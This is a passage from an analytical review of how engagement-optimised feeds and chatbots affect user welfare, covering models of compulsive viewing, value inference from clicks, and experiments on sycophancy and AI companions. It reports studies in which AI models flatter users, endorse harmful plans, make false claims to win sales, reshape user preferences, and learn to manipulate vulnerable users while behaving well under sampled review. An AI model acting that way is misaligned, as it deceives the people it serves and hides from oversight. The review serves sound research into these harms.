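The averages don't show why B is bad for her. Its first 10 items might be worth 2.4 each, twice as much as A's, and the next 20 worth nothing. By then she would have had enough, but would keep watching because the next video starts by itself. In the model, this means *q* = 0.9 and *p* ≈ 0.95. If a screen after every fifth item let her choose whether to continue, and this gave her reflective side the decision, she would leave after 10 items with a gain of 14. The company would do better to keep B's videos and turn off autoplay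 than to switch to A.

| Feed | Items watched | Value received | Time spent | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| B with prompts | 10 | 24 | 10 | +14 |
| B, slightly less moreish | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The reflective side in the model also decides whether to open the app, and it would refuse to open B because it knows what usually happens next. B can therefore win a test only among users who have not yet learned how it affects them, or who arrive through a link without having decided to visit. A company that kept increasing the moreishness of its feed would see engagement climb and then suddenly fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people, often the heaviest users, who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

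The last row of the table shows what happens if the company stops just before that point. They prove the general result that if a platform can change only moreishness, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

### When engagement is a good guide

Engagement is sometimes a good measure of what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and less value per item. The second case can arise even when the user has perfect self-control. Suppose three videos worth 3 each show her how to fix a tap. After subtracting 1 per video for her time, she gains 6. A series of ten videos worth 1.4 each keeps her longer, but she gains only 4. An assistant that takes ten messages to explain what it could explain in three creates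 the same problem.

If no available content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement is nearly as good for the user as maximising her net value. Let *α* be the highest moreishness of any content, *β* the most by which its value per item can differ from some typical value *v*₀, and *T* the length of a session with the best content. Then the user loses at most

2*βT* + *α*(*v*₀ + *β*)/(1 − *α*)

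With *v*₀ = 2, *β* = 0.05, *α* = 0.1 and *T* = 10, this comes to about 1.2, out of a possible net value of about 10. Kleinberg and colleagues call such content "salad", as opposed to "junk food".

Some moreishness can also benefit the user. Suppose the company can make feed A more enjoyable only by making it more moreish, so that value per item is 1.2 + 0.4*p*. At *p* = 0.5, the user watches 11 items and her net value rises from 2 to 3. At *p* = 0.84, she watches about 15 and her net value is zero. Engagement and welfare rise together at first, but then welfare falls while engagement keeps rising, and the company cannot tell from session lengths alone where this starts.

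Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate the model's parameters for any real platform, so it cannot be used to tell which platforms serve salad. They also assume that a user's tastes stay the same and that she can predict fairly well what a visit will be worth to her. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep returning to feed B and lose 6 each time.

### Measurements that would expose the error

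The company could ask users how satisfied they were after each session and compare the answers with session length. In feed A, satisfaction would increase steadily with length. In feed B, with the numbers above, it would increase up to about nine items and then fall. Kleinberg and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that content is valuable but very moreish. The company could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay. In feed B, they would say 10 items on average, compared with 30 in the log. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted time, because it is also zero for someone who never visits.

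Companies can also gather evidence without asking users anything. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably becoming more moreish. A company that measures only the sessions of people who open the app will miss this. Companies could also add optional breaks and see who leaves. People who are still interested will continue, while those who stayed only on impulse will often leave.

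Most of this is cheap for a firm that already records visits and runs A/B tests. Surveys cost more and produce far less data than logs, but the company needs only enough answers to find out whether engagement is misleading. The prompts also remove 20 of every 30 views in feed B, so a company that sells advertising would lose money on every user in the test.

Some firms already optimize for effects beyond the current session. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that Pinterest has deployed to reward recommendations for their later effects, including deeper sessions and new uses of the site. In A/B tests, the system improved measures of both engagement and retention. Retention should be a better signal than session length, because the reflective side has more influence over whether to open an app than over whether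 to watch one more item. But a user who only breaks even, as on the less moreish version of feed B, still has no reason to stay away.

All these measurements can also help a company that does not care about its users' happiness. If it earns money from each view and learns exactly how moreish its content is, it will choose the 24-item version of feed B over the 10-item version. The research would save the user from a loss of 6, but she would get none of the available gain of 14. Whether better measurement helps users depends on the incentives described in the previous section.

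### Inferring the mental state behind a click

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) offers a more general solution. It compares a company to a submarine commander who wants to map the sea around him but has only sonar echoes. He can turn the echoes into distances because physicists know how sound travels through water. A company that wants to know what its users value has only their clicks, so it needs a theory of how mental states produce clicks. The paper calls inferring mental states from behaviour an inversion problem. More clicks make predictions of clicks more accurate, but they do not supply the theory.

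Their main example is an audit of Facebook by Agan and co-authors. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even when the auditors controlled for interest in the content. In India, it also ranked posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The auditors did not find this bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This suggests that the feed had learned, from users' quick scrolling, a bias that they do not endorse on reflection.

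A company can start by comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article takes little, while reading it to the end or commenting on it takes more. If a type of content does much better on the quick measures than on the slow ones, its clicks are probably misleading. Giving the slow measures more weight helps, but there is less data for them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) notes that behavioural signals collected in large volumes disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. A company's most plentiful data may therefore be the least informative about considered preferences.

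Impulse affects even the slow measures, so the company has to extrapolate to estimate what users would prefer on reflection. Suppose celebrity gossip beats science videos by three to one in clicks and by two to one in videos watched to the end. If the trend continues linearly, users might like the two equally on reflection. If it flattens out, they might still prefer gossip by 1.8 to one. The company can't tell from its logs which is right. It needs to know the size of such effects, but psychologists usually predict only their direction.

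A small survey can supply some of the missing information. If a sample shows that 50-year-olds regret eating crisps while teenage athletes do not, a shop can apply that finding to millions of customers it never surveyed. *The Inversion Problem* also describes a commercial success in web search, where engines treated clicks on the top result as a sign of quality until eye-tracking studies helped to measure how often people click it just because it is at the top. Correcting for this improved the rankings, even though nobody had a complete theory of what searchers want.

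The search example shows that some inversion research pays for itself. But according to *The Inversion Problem*, general mathematical theories of such behaviour are mostly lacking, and methods for building them into machine learning and personalising the result are entirely lacking. This is roughly what we would expect from Arrow's argument about basic research, though the difficulty of the problem could also explain it.

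### Value as a hidden variable

Statisticians have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or quality of life, by combining several indicators. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for notifications at Twitter, where Belli worked. They treated whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and estimated the probability that she values it given everything she did with it.

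The method needs an anchor, which is one kind of behaviour whose relation to value the company is willing to assume. The anchor here is pressing the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

In a simplified example of this inference, with invented numbers, users click on 300 of 1,000 notifications, and the company assumes that they value half of the 1,000. Users had clicked on half of the notifications on which they pressed "See less often". If these are typical of unwanted notifications, users clicked on 250 of the 500 unwanted ones and only 50 of the 500 valued ones. Only 50 of the 300 clicks, or 17%, would then be on notifications that users valued, so the company should send fewer notifications that people click on.

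Milli and colleagues got a similarly odd result from an early version of their model, in which most kinds of engagement made value less likely. They found that people often open a notification to see what it is before rejecting it, so the rejected notifications were not typical. They added this to the model and used notifications that Twitter had sent at random to estimate how people treat unwanted ones. If users click on 18% of the random notifications, and the company assumes that all of these are unwanted, then 90 of the 300 clicks went to unwanted notifications and 210 to valued ones, so a click now means a 70% chance that the user valued the notification.

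In Milli and colleagues' data, the correction raised the figure for a click from 32% to 65%. The figure was 77% for watching a video and 93% for replying. The model also estimated that a long stay in the app is better evidence of value when the notification brought the user there (91%) than when she was already in the app (64%).

These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that using random notifications gives only a rough estimate. If Twitter had previously selected notifications to attract clicks, people would click on the selected ones more often whether or not they valued them, and the method would count the extra clicks as evidence of value. They also revised the model because its first results looked wrong, then judged the new one partly by whether its results looked right. This is a reasonable first check, but they recommend others, such as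 comparing the measure with users' survey answers, and did not report doing them.

The anchor matters even more, because it determines what "value" means. The "See less often" button identifies notifications that annoy people. Someone who enjoys a late-night fan theory and regrets it the next morning would never press the button, so the model would probably count the fan theory as valuable. To detect that regret, the company would need a different anchor, perhaps a question the next day, which would interrupt some users. The rest of the method costs little. Milli and colleagues used three days of logs, an existing button, and random notifications of the kind companies often send for A/B tests.

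### When the system changes what people want

In the models so far, the user's preferences stay fixed while the company tries to discover them. But a recommendation system can also change those preferences, which gives it another way to score well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this by letting the system's actions alter what a person wants.

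Consider a system that earns a point whenever a user likes its suggestion. Her varied tastes make her hard to please, and she likes 60% of what a varied feed suggests. If the system instead suggests only one television series, she likes 50% of the suggestions for the first five sessions, then becomes a fan and likes 90%. Over 30 sessions with one suggestion each, the varied feed earns 18 points on average and the single series earns 2.5 + 22.5 = 25. The system earns more by making her easier to satisfy. Nobody has to intend this, because training favours whatever earned more points.

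The varied feed does better if the company counts only the first six sessions, but the single series does better if it counts seven or more. Longer time horizons, which seemed like a remedy for short-term thinking, can therefore reward a system for changing people. If the company assumes that tastes are fixed, it will also misread the rise from 60% to 90% as a sign that the system has come to understand her better.

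Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, mention the risk that AI assistants may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable. Not every change in preferences is harmful. Pinterest's system rewards recommendations that lead people to use the site for things outside their established interests. *The Inversion Problem* gives a reason to welcome this, since people explore too little and their past choices understate how much they like variety. Higher engagement and retention would not show whether Pinterest had helped people find something they enjoy or merely created a new habit.

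Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people have no fixed set of preferences to discover. People's momentary wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values all change with age, circumstances and experience. They propose that designers aim for changes that people endorse on reflection and that do not result from manipulation. This would require a company to follow the same people over time, which costs much more than analysing a few days of logs.

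An assistant can also do harm by keeping people as they are. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model users whose values adapt to a changing society while their assistants pull them towards a record of their past values. If society changes at a steady speed, the user eventually trails behind it by

speed × (*a* + *l*)/(*l* × *w*)

where *a* is the assistant's influence on her, *l* is how fast it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from her surroundings. With the paper's default settings (*a* = 0.1, *l* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05) and a speed of 0.002 per step, she trails by 0.08, twice as far as she would without the assistant. If its influence rises to 0.5, she trails by 0.24. But the distance between her and the assistant stays at 0.02 in both cases, so it still seems to understand her and she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap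 and show that sycophancy makes it harder to escape.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the model, the assistant can only pull people towards their past, and the best values are defined as those that fit current society, so more influence has to be worse. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral necessity. The model is still useful for deciding what to measure, because a company that checks only whether its assistant agrees with the user would miss the problem.

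### Who decides that a choice was a mistake?

Each of these methods requires someone to decide which behaviour to trust. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real preferences. *The Inversion Problem* does much the same, though it concedes that nobody can measure true preferences. Milli and colleagues say that the designer decides what "value" means. A critic could object that a company should not tell an adult she spent her evening badly.

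The critic has a point, because quick responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, as *The Inversion Problem* notes. Asking people does not fully solve the problem either. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A company that writes its own survey can therefore influence the answer, even unintentionally.

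But a company that refuses to judge still influences what people do. For example, someone decided to turn on autoplay, which affects how long users stay. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral. They note that schools and public health services deliberately shape preferences, such as those about smoking. This comparison supports their general point, but it is a weaker reason to trust companies, because a health service does not earn more when people smoke.

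Companies can avoid much of the dispute by letting users set their own limits. The prompt in feed B and a bedtime the user chose herself both leave the decision to her. Kleinberg and colleagues add that voluntary limits are useful evidence. If more people turn on break reminders as a platform optimises for engagement, the added engagement is probably making users worse off. Voluntary limits work less well for people who don't notice they have a problem.

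It also fails once a system has changed what someone wants, since the devoted fan may see no reason to set a limit. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to take a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. In the example of the television series, the single-series feed scores 25 by her likes as they occurred, but only 15 by her original tastes. The varied feed scores 18, so it comes out ahead only if her original tastes get more than 70% of the weight. Her viewing history cannot show what that weight should be, and a survey after the change would record only the views she holds as a fan.

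## Controlled experiments: what people approve of and what serves them

A company's logs show what people did with its product, but not how they would have fared with a different one. Researchers can find out by extending the A/B test to ask everyone how they are some weeks later, and may include a group that gets no product at all. If people do better with the version they rate higher or use more, optimising for ratings or use serves them. Otherwise, the company is studying the wrong outcome. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, suspect that chatbot developers are making this mistake. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, they argue that developers train on what people prefer in the moment as if it reliably predicted what will benefit them later.

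Most effects in these experiments are small. Researchers usually report them in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. With an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### Time away from social media

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly divided the 61% who asked for less than $102 into a group they paid to deactivate and a control group.

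Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly on television and partly with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

By revealed preference, Facebook was worth about $100 a month to the typical user, yet people who gave it up felt slightly better. These findings can both be right, because people use Facebook to follow the news and keep in touch, and may accept feeling slightly worse in return. The gain in well-being was also small, and the experiment left out the 39% who valued Facebook most. The lasting drop in use is harder to reconcile with the idea that people had been using Facebook exactly as much as they wanted.

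Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested that idea more directly in *Digital Addiction*, with about 2,000 Android users. They paid some participants to cut their use of social media and browsers for three weeks, and gave others an app for setting their own daily limits. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, as one would expect if scrolling is partly a habit. Participants with the app cut their use by about 16% over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to set limits. From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

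The 31% estimate depends on an economic model. The voluntary limits need less interpretation, because people who were content with their use would have had little reason to set them. But if the estimate is about right, people intend more than two-thirds of the time they spend on these apps, so engagement is a poor measure of what they want but still a useful one.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how a feed selects posts, which neither earlier experiment did. In early 2023, about 800 Twitter users saw both the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had selected for them and the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side,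 compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political tweets selected by the ranking, though they slightly preferred its selections across all topics.

So Twitter's ranking served people fairly well on most subjects and badly on politics. A ranking based on what users said they wanted contained less anger and hostility, but it also risked showing them fewer views from the other side. Seeing fewer opposing views might be bad for users, or for the country, even if it is what users say they want. The audit's questions were about tweets rather than users' lives, so it compares revealed with stated preferences but does not measure long-term welfare.

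### One flattering conversation

A chatbot can earn good ratings by agreeing with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how such agreement affects people who want advice about a quarrel.

The researchers first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed users' actions 48% more often than human advisers did on general requests for advice, and they endorsed harmful or dishonest plans 47% of the time.

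The last two figures count only answers that clearly took a side. On general advice, that left a median of 885 of the 3,027 answers per model. But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the rest in various ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the figures describe older models than most people use now.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read either an answer that took their side or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

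| Experiment | People | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The numbers are differences, on seven-point scales, between people who received flattering answers and people who received disapproving ones. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who received flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

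Yet in the live chats, people rated the flattering chatbot 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. These differences are modest, but RLHF can greatly amplify a small preference. For example, if 55 of 100 raters prefer the flattering answer and the penalty for departing from the original model is weak (a weight of 0.1), a chatbot that flattered half the time before training will flatter 88% of the time afterward.

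Two remedies a company might try first did not work. A machine-like tone did not change the effect on people's judgement. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but flattery swayed them as much as when they believed a human had written it.

It is less certain how much of the effect comes from flattery, because the comparison chatbot was not neutral. In a preliminary version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from the second chatbot's criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and report that people often read neutral answers as approval.

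Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral chatbot. Because language models tend to flatter by default, they had a second model remove the praise from its answers. In an additional study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so this result does not contradict theirs. But it suggests that one flattering conversation does less damage compared with talking to a neutral chatbot than compared with talking to a critical one.

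In the imagined disputes, the community's verdict provides a standard for whether an apology was due, and Cheng and colleagues got similar verdicts from other crowdworkers. The live chats also lack such a standard, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side. Some of those 800 people were presumably right, and a chatbot that told them so gave them good advice.

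### When the conversations continue

People might tire of flattery after a week, or it might harm them only as it accumulates. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a census-representative sample of Americans for a three-week trial and analyzed data from 1,364 participants. One group talked to a flattering chatbot, another to the neutral one, a third to one that challenged their views, and a fourth to no chatbot. Participants in the chatbot groups held 12 conversations each, on topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

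By the end, people with the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The remaining gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations). A separate experiment with 592 people suggests why. After a single flattering conversation, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them.

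The trial also produced several null results. People with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. They felt no less understood by other people, scored the same on intellectual humility, and rated themselves no further above the average person. The last three measures were among the four main outcomes that Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered. Social satisfaction was a secondary, exploratory measure, so the finding that gives the paper its title needs replication more than the others do. Because the researchers picked topics on which flattery was likely to mislead, the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

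Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. The people who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that looked only at which chatbot won would take this as support for flattery, and would overlook that it had measured comfort and that 45% of people wanted something else.

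Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied warmth rather than agreement. To vary warmth like the dose of a drug, they found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to behaving like a friend, including joking, showing emotion and confiding in the user. They then added that direction to the model's activity at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (very warm). A representative sample of 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

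On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They judged both equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers usually train on overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

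A company could correct part of this error by collecting its ratings after a month. But the warm versions were still 4 points ahead then, so the company would make the same choice with a little less confidence. Other commercial measures would favour warmth even more. People who had talked to the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet talking to the warm versions did not improve their emotional or social health over the month. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, and the 95% confidence interval excludes effects larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Neither ratings nor return visits would reveal this, so a company would have to ask about users' health.

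Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5 and fell at +1, where people seemed to find the chatbot excessive. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to about 0.28. If their curve holds for commercial models, developers who followed ratings alone would still have had reason to make their chatbots somewhat warmer.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their feelings changed. The largest group, 45%, came to like the chatbot more and to miss it more, which is little cause for concern. Another 23% missed it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. Calling it dependence may be too strong, because "missing it" meant feeling sad at the end of conversations,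 and much of the increase came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access.

### Whether people end up better off

People act on what chatbots tell them, so good advice could help them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions varied across these groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies.

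Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Even when the advice could have serious consequences, more than 60% followed it. But those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group right after the conversation, and by the follow-up there was no difference. They also did not credit the advice with improving how they felt any more than the hobby group did.

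Some results favoured the chatbot. People whose chatbot had personal information about them followed its advice a little more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than people whose chatbot lacked it. Harmful advice was rare. A filter flagged and replaced dangerous messages, and the researchers later judged that 0.09% of all messages might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one.

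The trial cannot show that the advice was useless, because it compared two kinds of chatbot conversation and had no group without one. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor test of career advice, which may take a year to help, or never help. But the result is a problem for any company that treats influence as evidence of benefit. Personal advice would have looked like a clear success if measured by how often users acted on suggestions, even though the questionnaires did not show a benefit.

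*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

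The paper's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and depended more on it. But they had chosen how long to talk, so this finding does not come from that random assignment. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonely and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which does not rule out such cases.

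The differences between the assigned groups were small and partly favourable. With equal time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but also less dependent. These comparisons are not purely randomised, because the voices made people talk longer. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so holding time constant removes some of the voice's effect. The advantages of voice also faded among the heaviest users.

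On average, the engaging voice raised use by about 40% with no clear sign of harm, so this trial offers little support for the view that engagement and welfare usually conflict. It also can't show that ChatGPT helped people. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but so did time with other people, and because the trial had no group without a chatbot, either change could have been due to the season.

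The most favourable evidence concerns companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship or romance. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The benefit recurred over a week of daily use. Denton and colleagues, who are mostly critical, also cite evidence that companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network.

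In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people benefited mainly because they felt heard. People valued much the same thing in the flattering chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, so the feature that comforts a lonely person at first may, within a month, make her friends seem slow to understand her. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warm chatbots lifted people's mood after each conversation, but the lift shrank over the weeks and never appeared in the measures of health. None of this shows that companions are harmful on balance, since an evening's comfort is worth having for someone with nobody to call, even if it has no lasting effect.

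### Training for sales, votes and clicks

In all these trials, researchers decided how the chatbot would behave. In another kind of experiment, researchers train a model on the commercial signal and look at what the model learns.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would probably have missed the manipulation. Extra safety training and automatic filters helped in some cases and backfired in others.

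Simulated users may be more gullible than real ones, but evidence from 2025 weakened this objection. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and Cheng and colleagues then showed that real people also prefer flattery. Neither the withdrawal nor the study confirms the more alarming result, in which a model singled out vulnerable users.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models for market success rather than ratings. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about real news. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority picked. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. Another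 model checked the results for false claims and other harmful content.

The table shows the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Texts with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
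| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stick to the facts. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

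The trade-off was less tidy than El and Zou's headline figures suggest. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods, and the election figures come from two different models. The relative increases also start from a low base, so the 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest increase, 188.6% for Qwen's posts, is substantial in absolute terms too, at about 31 more false posts per thousand.

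The results also don't show that the models had to mislead people to succeed. Only 2.6% of Llama's trained pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches won because of the misrepresentation, they would explain less than half of the roughly six-point gain, so most of it must have come from something else. That may have been livelier writing, which a company could try to keep while removing the false claims. Qwen's sales pitches support this, since they became less accurate but sold hardly any better.

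El and Zou also tested some of the results with real people, who chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The training therefore works on people as well as simulated customers, at least for first impressions. But nobody in the experiment bought anything, so there were no returns or bad reviews from people whose product lacked the promised features. Returns and bad reviews give real sellers a reason to check for false claims. A reader who shares a false news post faces almost no such consequences, which makes social media the more worrying case.

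### Short trials and paid volunteers

No participant in these trials used a chatbot for more than four weeks, and many of the possible harms and benefits take longer to appear. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. A four-week trial might have recorded only the gain in productivity. Some harms could also fade over time, if people learn to discount flattery or go back to their friends once the novelty has gone.

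Another difficulty is that participants are paid to stay. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for the whole month, and 84% of those who used a chatbot in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues completed all 12 sessions. Outside a trial, some of these people would have stopped within days and others would have talked for hours at a time. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, just above the required five. Researchers therefore learn little from such trials about the heaviest users, who cause the most concern. They also cannot measure retention, which matters greatly to companies. Researchers have to ask people whether they would come back, while companies can observe this directly and run A/B tests on millions of unpaid users.

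The trials are also not direct evidence of how companies choose their research. Low ratings for honest advice give a company a motive to ignore the problem, but it may not act on that motive, and OpenAI's staff helped to run one of the trials. As for cost, Cheng and colleagues paid $2.50 to each participant in one of their imagined-dispute experiments, or about $2,100 for the 832 people they recruited. Staff time adds to that, and a year-long trial would cost far more, but a large chatbot company that has never checked what flattery does to its users could not plausibly cite the expense as its reason.

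## Company records: social media platforms

Social media platforms can track and survey millions of users for months without paying them, so they have better evidence than any university of whether they serve their users well. Staff papers, leaked documents and court records show part of what platforms have done with that evidence.

A useful study has four possible outcomes: the company never runs it, runs it but keeps the result private, publishes the result without acting on it, or changes the product because of it.

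### Tests that ran long enough

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Their review came out of a workshop with 18 participants, mostly from seven platforms and three universities. Tests this short can favour a worse product. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, gives the example of a search engine whose results deteriorate. The number of searches rises at first because people have to search more often to find what they need, and they give up on the engine only later.

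Short tests can also mislead a company about advertising. Suppose a results page carries two ads and people click on each 3% of the time, which makes 6 clicks per 100 pages. In a short test, adding a third ad raises this to 9. But if the extra ads are poor, people learn to ignore all of them. Once the click rate for each ad has fallen to 1.8%, three ads bring in only 5.4 clicks per 100 pages, fewer than two did before.

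*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the researchers measured this kind of learning at Google. Seasonal swings and other changes to the ad system could hide the small effect in a longer A/B test, so they compared two groups that saw the same version of the page. One group had seen it every day, often for about three months. The other was a new random sample each day of users who normally saw the ordinary page. Any difference in how often the two groups clicked had to come from what the first group had learned. As a second method, the researchers gave everyone the same page after an ordinary A/B test had ended and checked whether the groups still behaved differently.

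The effect was strong on phones, where Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business but give no revenue figure. In 2011 Google had also changed its ad auction to account for each ad's long-term effect, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after they clicked.

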